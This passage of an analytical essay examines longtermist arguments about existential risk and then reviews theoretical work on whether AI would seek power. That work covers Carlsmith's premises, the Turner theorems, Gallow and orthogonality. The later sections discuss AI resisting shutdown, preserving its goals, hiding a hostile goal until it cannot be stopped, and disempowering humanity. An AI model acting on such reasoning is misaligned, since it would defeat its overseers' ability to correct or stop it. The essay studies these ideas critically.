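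Bostrom's reduction of 10<sup>−8</sup> must be a reduction in cumulative risk, because humanity must survive all ten million centuries to live all 10<sup>16</sup> lives. For the chance of surviving that long to reach even 10<sup>−8</sup>, the risk in each century can be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6, but solving (1 − r)<sup>10,000,000</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup> gives 1.8.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, but thinks it misleading to call such a change tiny.

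He adds that people alive now can reduce the risk in their own century, and perhaps in the next few, but can probably do very little about the risk a million years from now. Suppose they reduce this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup>, while the risk in every later century stays at 20%. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last about four more, so preventing extinction now saves about five centuries of life. In Bostrom's scenario each century contains a billion lives. The expected gain is 10<sup>−8</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 50 lives instead of 100 million.

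That result assumes that the risk never falls. In the comments on Thorstad's post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a reader named Dan proposed splitting the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Increasing the 1% to 1.01% is then enough to raise the chance of the billion-year future by 10<sup>−8</sup>. People alive today don't have to make the distant future safer, as long as there is some chance that it will be safe anyway.

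Thorstad replied that anyone who uses such a model must still argue for the numbers in it, since "assignments of probability are not arguments". This is fair, but it applies equally to a constant risk of 20%, which is also an assumption about future centuries. The issue is not visible in Bostrom's calculation because it uses a single number for the whole future and leaves out when the danger comes.

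### Other ways to go extinct

Even a programme that eliminates one danger leaves all the others in place. Thorstad calls these other dangers background risk, and he illustrates their importance using Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of biosecurity. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its original level, in a world that would otherwise support a population of ten billion for a million years.

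Suppose the biological risk is 1% per century, which is within the range of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most pessimistic model. Cutting it by a hundredth reduces the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. They multiply this reduction by the 10<sup>16</sup> life-years in the million-year future, which gives an expected gain of 10<sup>12</sup> life-years at a cost of $0.25 each.

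If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about four centuries beyond this one, rather than 10,000. If the programme cuts the biological risk in every century, total risk falls from 20% to 19.99% and the expected future grows from 4 centuries to 4.0025. With 10<sup>12</sup> life-years in a century, the extra 0.0025 centuries add 2.5 billion life-years, at $100 each.

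Thorstad thinks it is more realistic to assume that the programme would reduce the risk only in this century. It would then have a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing the loss of five centuries of life, which is an expected gain of 500 million life-years at $500 each. He estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. Under this assumption, the programme is five times less cost-effective than these charities instead of 400 times more, although it reduces this century's biological risk by the same amount in both cases.

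If the total risk were only 1% per century, all of it biological, the same one-century programme would cost $25 per life-year, well below the charities' cost. The far-future case for biosecurity is therefore stronger if the world is otherwise fairly safe. Thorstad also points out that the original estimate is wrong to multiply separate estimates of the number of catastrophes per century and the number of future lives. The two are not independent, because a more dangerous future contains fewer people.

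The same reasoning applies to AI. If a laboratory found a perfect method of controlling superintelligence, but the existential risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war remained at 20% per century, the discovery would add a few centuries to humanity's expected future. That benefit is large but not astronomical.

### How many people there would be

Longtermists often estimate the future population by assuming that a planet will hold about as many people as it could support. Thorstad calls this neglecting population dynamics. People do not keep having children until they run out of room. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and most demographers expect the world's population to begin shrinking by about 2100.

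The Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper contrasts two pictures of the future. MacAskill drew future people as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, assuming that women have 1.8 children on average, arrive at no more than three such figures. Their total is so much smaller because the population shrinks. It needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at 1.8 each generation is six-sevenths the size of the one before. All future generations then add up to only six times the present one, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

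One might reply that groups with high birth rates will grow as a share of the population and eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children do not always adopt their parents' attitudes to family size, and that these groups would need centuries to become dominant, during which society could adapt. These are good reasons to doubt a quick reversal, but much weaker reasons to think that fertility will stay at 1.8 for thousands of years, an assumption as speculative as the one that people will fill every habitable planet. If digital minds are possible, birth rates may also be a poor guide to how many there will be, since someone could copy a program as often as the hardware allowed.

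Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, find that in standard population models, interventions other than preventing extinction also have lasting benefits and are at least as cost-effective. If the size of each generation depends on the size of the last, for example, adding people today also adds people to every later generation. A longtermist who accepted such a model would still care mostly about the far future, but would have no reason to give preventing extinction special priority.

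### The time of perils

In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that, on most assumptions, people who believe existential risk is very high have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. That is 4 centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

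In this model, eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly one century of human life, whatever the risk was. Eliminating a 20% risk gives a one-in-five chance of saving five centuries, and eliminating a 0.1% risk gives a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,000 centuries. Saving a century of human life would be a great achievement, but it would be worth less than saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

Thorstad then tries several ways of raising the value of reducing risk. In one, each century is worth more than the one before, so that the tenth from now is worth 100 times the present one and the hundredth 10,000 times. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth as much as 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000. In another, people today can cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever. If the risk is 20%, this is worth only five-ninths of a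 century.

The time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is one assumption that does make a large difference. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table gives Thorstad's values, in present centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by one tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

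| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The perilous period has to be short, or something else will probably kill everyone before it ends. The later risk also has to be very low, because otherwise there will not be much of a future to protect.

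A calculation with round numbers shows how much the longtermist case depends on the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose that each century contains 10<sup>12</sup> life-years and that a programme reduces the risk of extinction this century by one in 10,000. If the risk stays at 20% in later centuries, the programme gains 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> life-years. If there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to zero after this century and remain there for 10,000 centuries, the programme gains about 10<sup>11</sup> life-years, or 200 times as much, and nearly all of this comes from the 10% chance. Among the eight billion people alive now, the programme saves 800,000 lives in expectation whether or not the hypothesis is true, because that figure depends only on this century's risk.

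At a price of $250 billion, the programme would be as cost-effective as the $100-per-life-year charities if the chance of lasting safety were about 0.2%. The longtermist therefore does not need to be confident that a safe age is coming. But the real chance may be no higher than that, because lasting safety requires 10,000 centuries without a single accident, war or invention that is fatal to humanity.

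One reason people give for expecting such an age is that humanity may grow wise enough to handle its own power, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad replies that they say little about how wisdom would reduce risk by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the pessimist's argument needs. It would help if nations learned to act as one, but their reason to reduce existential risk would grow by much less than that. A country with 5% of the world's population would have 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India and China, which each contain more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven.

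Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. He acknowledges that if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety, but each country would rather let others pay to protect the world.

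A further argument is that AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity capable of managing every other danger. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside, saying that it involves conceptual and empirical questions too difficult for one paper. It is the most important possibility for the debate about AI, because many people who expect a superintelligence to be dangerous also think that a well-behaved one could prevent wars and pandemics. If they are right, superintelligence is the reason why risk is so high now and also why it might later be so low. But they then have to show that people can build a superintelligence, that its makers can control it, and that civilisation would remain safe under it for thousands of centuries. The last claim has received much less argument than the other two.

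### Influence that fades

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models the worry that our influence on the future fades with time. He considers an act that makes humanity more likely to be in some good state, such as being alive. Later events may cancel the difference the act made. If a donor helps to prevent an AI catastrophe this century but a pandemic kills everyone in the next, the donor's effect ends with the pandemic. If the probability of such cancelling events is 1% per century, the act's expected influence halves in about 69 centuries, and if it is 20%, in just over three.

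The value at stake may grow even as the influence of present actions fades. In one version of Tarsney's model, humanity spreads from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. According to the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, reducing existential risk then beats a near-term alternative as long as the long-run risk stays below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad's version assumes that settlers need a thousand years to fill a planet before they move on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145%. Both thresholds are far below the 20% risk that many longtermists assign to this century, so a longtermist who relies on the model must again assume that the risk will fall.

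Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, because even a small chance that influence lasts for billions of years can outweigh everything else. But he also concludes that, on some plausible views of the world, almost all of the value comes from those small chances, so the case depends on being willing to act on them.

### Small chances of enormous futures

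The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, suggests that there might be a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce existential risk to roughly zero, and a 10% chance of surviving other dangers until then. Together these reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe now by a factor of 100. But Bostrom once estimated that 10<sup>52</sup> happy people could live in the future. Even if this estimate has only one chance in 10,000 of being right, it contributes 10<sup>48</sup> expected lives. Reducing the risk by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would then save 10<sup>28</sup> expected lives, or 10<sup>26</sup> after dividing by 100.

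The blogger applies the same reasoning to population. If there is a 1% chance that people will try to create as many happy minds as possible, then falling birth rates reduce the total by another factor of 100, which hardly matters next to 10<sup>52</sup>. Even a civilisation certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years in space might produce an enormous amount of happiness first. For the total to be small, Thorstad would need to be almost certain that no such future is possible, and the blogger thinks nobody could justify that certainty.

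This is a good reply to the claim that Thorstad's corrections settle the matter by themselves. A mathematical model cannot rule out the possibility that it is wrong, and in an expected-value calculation that possibility may matter more than everything in the model. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a long-run risk of 20% per century and one of 0.1%. The average risk is about 10%, at which humanity would last around ten centuries. Averaging the expected survival times in the two cases instead gives about 500 centuries, nearly all of them from the lower-risk case.

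A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* pointed out that the reply also changes the longtermist argument. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a great many future people, and the reply adds the claim that technology, used well, can remove all the other dangers. The commenter wrote that anyone who does not believe in superintelligence has much less reason to accept this version.

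The reply also relies on fanaticism, which in decision theory means letting a tiny probability of an enormous value outweigh any certain, moderate good. Its best-known difficulty is Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to use magic to save 10<sup>30</sup> people if you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but give his story one chance in 10<sup>20</sup>. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then ten billion lives saved, which is more than the number of people on Earth. If you are still reluctant, he can add a few zeros to the number he promises to save.

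The obvious response is that the mugger's story becomes less believable as his promise grows. If making the promise ten times bigger always makes it at least ten times less likely to be true, a bigger promise doesn't have a higher expected value. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues similarly about a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout, saying that the chance of anyone paying the prize falls faster than the prize rises. Bentham's Bulldog rejects such solutions because they require the probability to shrink at just the right rate, and any doubt about that rate brings back the enormous expected values. This is a reasonable point about probability, but the mugger could use it to defend his own offer.

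Infinite values create a further problem for expected-value comparisons. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if there is any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds, the expected number is infinite. Another commenter replied that if one decision has infinite expected value, every decision does, because the same possibility remains whatever one chooses. For example, a donor who buys bednets might save the child who later discovers how to create those minds. Expected value would then no longer favour AI safety or any other option.

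The physicist Adrian Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, unintentionally illustrates that such reasoning can support many causes. He argues that a discovery beyond quantum theory might make computing far more powerful, and that it would be better for humans to make the discovery before AI systems do. He puts the chance that such physics will transform AI in the medium term at about 1%, and says that even credences a thousand times smaller than his could justify research programmes. Kent cautions that before trusting such a calculation we should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and look for other hypotheses with equally large stakes. His conclusion is also conditional on Pascal's mugging not requiring a drastic reduction in the stakes.

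Still, fanaticism is hard to avoid, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued. If you could save 1,000 people for certain, you would probably accept a 99% chance of saving 10,000 instead. You might then accept a slightly lower chance of saving 100,000, and so on, multiplying the number of people by ten each time and the probability by 0.99. Every exchange looks like an improvement. But after 2,000 of them, you have given up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for about one chance in 540 million of saving an unimaginable number. To avoid this result, you must either refuse one of the exchanges, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better than where you started.

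Some philosophers prefer to ignore probabilities below a threshold. But if a company is allowed to ignore any risk below one in a million, it can impose a one-in-two-million risk of disaster each day and ignore it every time. After a million days, the chance of at least one disaster is 39%. A defender of thresholds can say that the company should add up its risks before applying the threshold, but then has to explain which risks to add together, and whether one person's donation to AI safety counts separately or as part of everyone's.

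For AI, the odds depend on whether we count one donor's contribution or society's. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumed figures, $10,000 buys a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, which looks like Pascal's mugging, whereas society as a whole might reduce the risk by one in 1,000. People vote and recycle although their own contribution will almost certainly make no difference, and few call them fanatics. The more serious worry is the assumed size of the future. Acting on a 10% chance of a million safe years is an ordinary gamble on a large scale, but an argument that works only if the future holds 10<sup>52</sup> people relies on a number nobody can check instead of evidence.

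### Not knowing whether an act helps

Both sides have so far assumed that a programme to reduce existential risk does reduce it. Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run consequences are good or bad on balance. Greaves distinguishes two forms. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly alter the timing of everything they do afterwards, and so perhaps which children are born and whether one of them becomes a tyrant. But you have no more reason to think you have caused a tyrant to be born than to think you have prevented it. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks we can reasonably ignore such possibilities because they cancel out.

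Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, bednets save children, which affects the size of the population and, through it, economic growth, pollution and politics for generations. Experts dispute the direction of these effects. In a simpler case, Thorstad notes that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology can push an asteroid towards Earth.

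AI safety has the same difficulty. Research that makes AI systems more obedient may prevent a takeover, but it also makes the systems more useful and may speed up the race to build them. Warnings may also backfire. Altman has remarked that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI.

Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether a certain grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million or raises it by the same amount. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the expected effect lies between saving ten billion lives and losing ten billion. If the future is a thousand times larger, the possible gain and loss both grow a thousandfold, but we still don't know which to expect. Longtermists can defeat most other objections by pointing to the size of the future, but that doesn't answer the objection that we don't know whether an action raises or lowers the risk.

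Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people who do not know which action would help could fund research into the question or save their money until someone knows more. That is sensible where research is likely to produce an answer. It is also clearer for some measures than for others whether they would raise or lower risk. A treaty requiring laboratories to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, for instance, seems more likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe than to increase it.

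Torres argues that because we know so little about the far future, we should work on problems we understand, such as poverty. But anyone who counts future people equally must also count the long-run effects of relieving poverty, which are just as hard to predict. Cluelessness favours near-term causes only if we may set aside effects we cannot foresee. Doing so is easy to defend in cases of simple cluelessness, but in cases of complex cluelessness it requires a further argument or a moral view, like Torres's, that gives less weight to some of those effects.

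### Counting only people alive today

In expectation, the programme in the illustration saves 800,000 people who are alive now. It costs $250 billion, or about $312,500 per life, which is nearly 80 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. A donor who cared only about present people should buy the bednets. This supports a claim in *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AI safety probably needs some concern for future people to be a strong priority.

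However, the comparison depends on how much the risk reduction costs. A reduction of one in 10,000 would be as cost-effective as bednets if it cost $3.2 billion. Under Greaves and MacAskill's supposition about AI, $1 billion would save 80,000 people alive today in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, so a modest change in the assumptions could reverse the order.

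Governments use a different standard, ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it already justifies spending far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. American regulators are willing to impose costs of roughly $10 million for each death they expect to prevent. The United States has about 340 million people, so reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in 10,000 would save 34,000 Americans in expectation, which is worth $340 billion at $10 million each. The American government could therefore justify paying the entire $250 billion even if it counted only the benefit to Americans alive today.

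Thornley and Shulman also think the longtermist argument is too demanding for a democracy to act on. If a government counted 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at $10 million each, reducing the risk by one in 10,000 would be worth 10<sup>19</sup> dollars, tens of thousands of times the world's annual output. This would justify almost any sacrifice by living citizens, and voters could reasonably refuse. Thornley and Shulman argue that a policy citizens would accept for their own sake would reduce the risk nearly as much.

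This approach avoids the disputes over unborn people, the time of perils and fanaticism, but a government that cares only about its present citizens still needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much any particular measure would reduce the danger. If a $250 billion programme reduced the risk by only one in a million, it would save 340 Americans in expectation, at a cost of more than $700 million each. The benefits of AI to living people also count. Safety research may sacrifice few of them, but a long halt to AI development could delay medicines that would save people who are now ill.

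## Theoretical arguments that AI would seek power

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people who expect one to take control from humanity rely largely on theory about what capable agents would do. Their central idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as power, would be useful to agents with very different final goals. A machine with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess could both benefit from more computers, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off.

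### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this idea into an argument with six premises. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made each premise conditional on the ones before it and asked whether all six would hold by 2070:

1. Possibility: people can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.
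2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing perhaps more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
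6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

The possibility premise does not require superintelligence. A system that surpassed people only at hacking, strategy and persuasion might satisfy it, and that system could consist of many smaller programs working together.

For the incentives premise to hold, planning and strategic awareness must be useful, cheap to develop, or hard to keep out of a sophisticated system. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, but he warns against assuming that an AI will need some ability for a task because humans need it, since such predictions have a poor record. A company might also build a planner while trying to avoid it. If it automated its chief executive's work with separate programs, one to propose plans, one to predict profits and one to check that the plans are legal, the programs together would still choose actions for the sake of a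 goal.

In his premise about alignment difficulty, Carlsmith counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, whereas a misaligned AI is more like an employee who steals from the company. The premise would fail if aligned systems were as easy to build as misaligned ones, or if tests reliably exposed misaligned systems before anyone deployed them.

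Whether AI seeks power and disempowers people also depends on how people respond. A power-seeking AI would work against anyone who tried to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Even so, unless the takeover were very fast, it would succeed only if people kept failing to stop it after enormous damage had made the danger clear.

Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Someone who shares Torres's view of extinction would presumably judge it by how the people who lost power were treated rather than by humanity's lost potential.

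Carlsmith also gave each premise a rough probability, but readers can assess his reasoning without the numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises with narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and be able to tell training from deployment. Researchers can look for this awareness in existing systems, which they cannot do for permanent disempowerment.

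### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs something stronger than either. He distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
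- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's conclusion follows only if AI systems would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and the usefulness of power does not establish that they would. Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even those who pursue something useful may not pursue it without limit. Most people work for pay, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

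In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If a supercomputer would raise a robot's chance of delivering some milk from 99.9% to 99.91%, it is not obvious that the robot has a good reason to acquire one.

However, Thorstad asks for more than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith's premises are about some of the systems that people deploy, not a wide range of intelligent agents, and a catastrophe does not require most such agents to be dangerous. If developers deployed 1,000 independent systems, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of attempting a takeover, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would try. Real systems would be less independent, since copies of one model share the same goals, and a single system attempting a takeover might face opposition from all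 the others.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It always follows the course with the greatest total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less. One state is shutdown, which the agent can never leave.

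Suppose the agent can either shut down or go through a door and then stay permanently in one of two places, A or B. Shutdown, A and B are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent in some order, and it cares only about where it ends up. Shutdown has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, so the agent shuts down in those two and goes through the door in the other four. If there were nine places beyond the door and all ten values were different, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

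Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well the agent can expect to do from there, given uncertainty about what it values:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward from the best course starting at s, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, and the fraction containing it turns the total into an average per step. In the example, shutdown has a power of 2, the average of the three values. The position just beyond the door has a power of about 2.7, because the agent can take the better of A and B.

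The theorem extends this to much larger networks of states. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, then at least as many reassignments of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A companion result shows that, under further conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice, and in this sense "most" ways of assigning value favour avoiding shutdown.

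Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Real tasks often hide information from the agent, and trained systems rarely find the best possible course of action. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from perfect agents to agents that learn.

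### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad objects first that a tendency to avoid shutdown is not a tendency to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it began trying. Power in the theorem's sense also means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could be benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. An AI determined to stay on does have a motive to overpower anyone who could turn it off, as a defender might answer. But it might instead persuade them, hide from them or make itself too useful to lose, so the defender needs to explain why it would choose to overpower them.

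He challenges the counting itself with an example in which a large network of connected states, called Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can never leave Dreamland, and each state there represents something harmless, such as a way of counting sheep. If Dreamland had 18 states and the only alternatives were A and B, the best of the 20 states would lie in Dreamland in nine out of ten reassignments. By the reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, we should now expect them to enter Dreamland and stay there, and engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

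Thorstad sympathises with the reply that an intelligent agent would notice that Dreamland's states are nearly all alike and would not care how many there were. But he points out that accepting this reply means giving up the counting on which the conclusion about shutdown depends. Dreamland is not a practical safety measure, because nobody expects a real AI's values to be scattered at random over ways of counting sheep. For the same reason, nobody should assume that an AI's values are scattered at random over everything it could do instead of shutting down.

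Counting also ignores how an agent comes to have its values. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street or rob. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he didn't get his values by chance. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, three-quarters of the possible reassignments favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. His upbringing shaped his values, as training shapes an AI's, and Turner's model includes neither process.

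Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to modelling training. They consider only goals compatible with what the agent learned in training, then put the agent in a new situation where it could shut down. Under simplifying assumptions, it avoids shutdown for n out of every n + 1 of those goals. For a very patient agent, n is close to the number of states it can reach and keep returning to, so with nine such states it would avoid shutdown for about nine goals in ten. However, the proof gives every compatible goal equal weight. If training makes some of them far more likely than others, the proportion that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence of what the trained agent will do.

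### Desires chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if we know almost nothing about what an AI wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who always maximises expected utility and whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. We have no reason to expect her to prefer any one outcome to another, and knowing how much she wants one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she wants any other.

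If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. If she has more, she shows some weak biases, such as being somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This is because an act with many possible results averages out what she likes and dislikes, whereas a predictable act is more likely to be either the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, her chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

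Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them so that she is certain to choose the first outcome. Keeping her desires gives her two chances of getting something she likes instead of one. If her desires for the three possible results are equally random, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for any of 99 others, there is only a 1% chance that today's is the one she wants most. Similarly, even though any two plans are equally likely to appeal to her, her favourite will probably begin with acquiring computers if 90 out of 100 plans do. But plans with many later choices may also leave more to chance, and Gallow told a reader that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

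An agent can have more choices without being safer or more powerful. Gallow supposes that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many further choices and the safe option leads to none, so the bias makes her more likely to play. Killing everyone, like taking the safe option, might leave her with fewer choices, since other agents often force decisions on her.

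Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

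Gallow's result shows that little follows from an agent's rationality alone. But developers train an AI to complete tasks rather than choosing its desires at random, and if those tasks are long and ambitious, money and computers will usually help. A theorist who adds such assumptions may reach a stronger conclusion, but must defend them with evidence about training. Gallow calls for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want.

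### Whether a superintelligence would know better

The argument also assumes that a very intelligent agent could have a terrible goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who warn about AI rely on two different notions of intelligence. They mean general intelligence of the broad human kind when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, but instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, when they say that intelligence can go with any goal. If the premises use different notions of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

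An ordinary chess program poses no threat because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But people who can step back from a game can also ask whether winning matters, and an adult may let a child win so that they both enjoy themselves. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine could work out that killing everyone would help it win, but not that some things are more important than winning. They think that supporters of the argument have no good reason to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

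The best answer is that the machine could consider both its own goal and an alternative, and act only on its own. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a superintelligence wants only to make paperclips, and someone suggests that it should protect ecosystems instead. It can understand the suggestion, but it will judge the new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and will usually reject it. A swindler may likewise understand why fraud is wrong and use that knowledge to seem trustworthy.

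Moral understanding would protect us only if objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström admits that if all three hold, his defence largely fails, because he assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal such as making paperclips. Even then, people might not be safe, since the true morality might favour replacing them with something that feels more pleasure.

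*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges the assumption that a rational agent will protect its goals. The paper argues that an agent does not fail to take the means to its ends by giving up a goal, so rationality does not forbid the change. Even if this is right about what rationality requires, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can still predict that a new goal would lead to fewer paperclips, and decide against the change for that reason.

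The objection about two notions of intelligence therefore does not refute the argument, but the orthogonality thesis supports less than people sometimes suppose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the claim that an intelligent AI could have hostile goals and then writing as if they had shown that it probably would. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be mistaken, and say the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

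### How training could go wrong

A more persuasive case for concern begins with how people train AI. Developers often cannot state exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable. The AI may then find a way to earn the reward without doing what they wanted, a problem called reward mis-specification. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs.

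Even with the right reward, an AI may learn the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, which had learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, destroyed the forest when trees were scarce.

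People can usually correct a bad goal if they find it early, but developers may not notice such mistakes because they cannot easily read an AI's goals from its internal workings. A system that wanted to disempower people would also have a reason to hide that goal until nobody could stop it.

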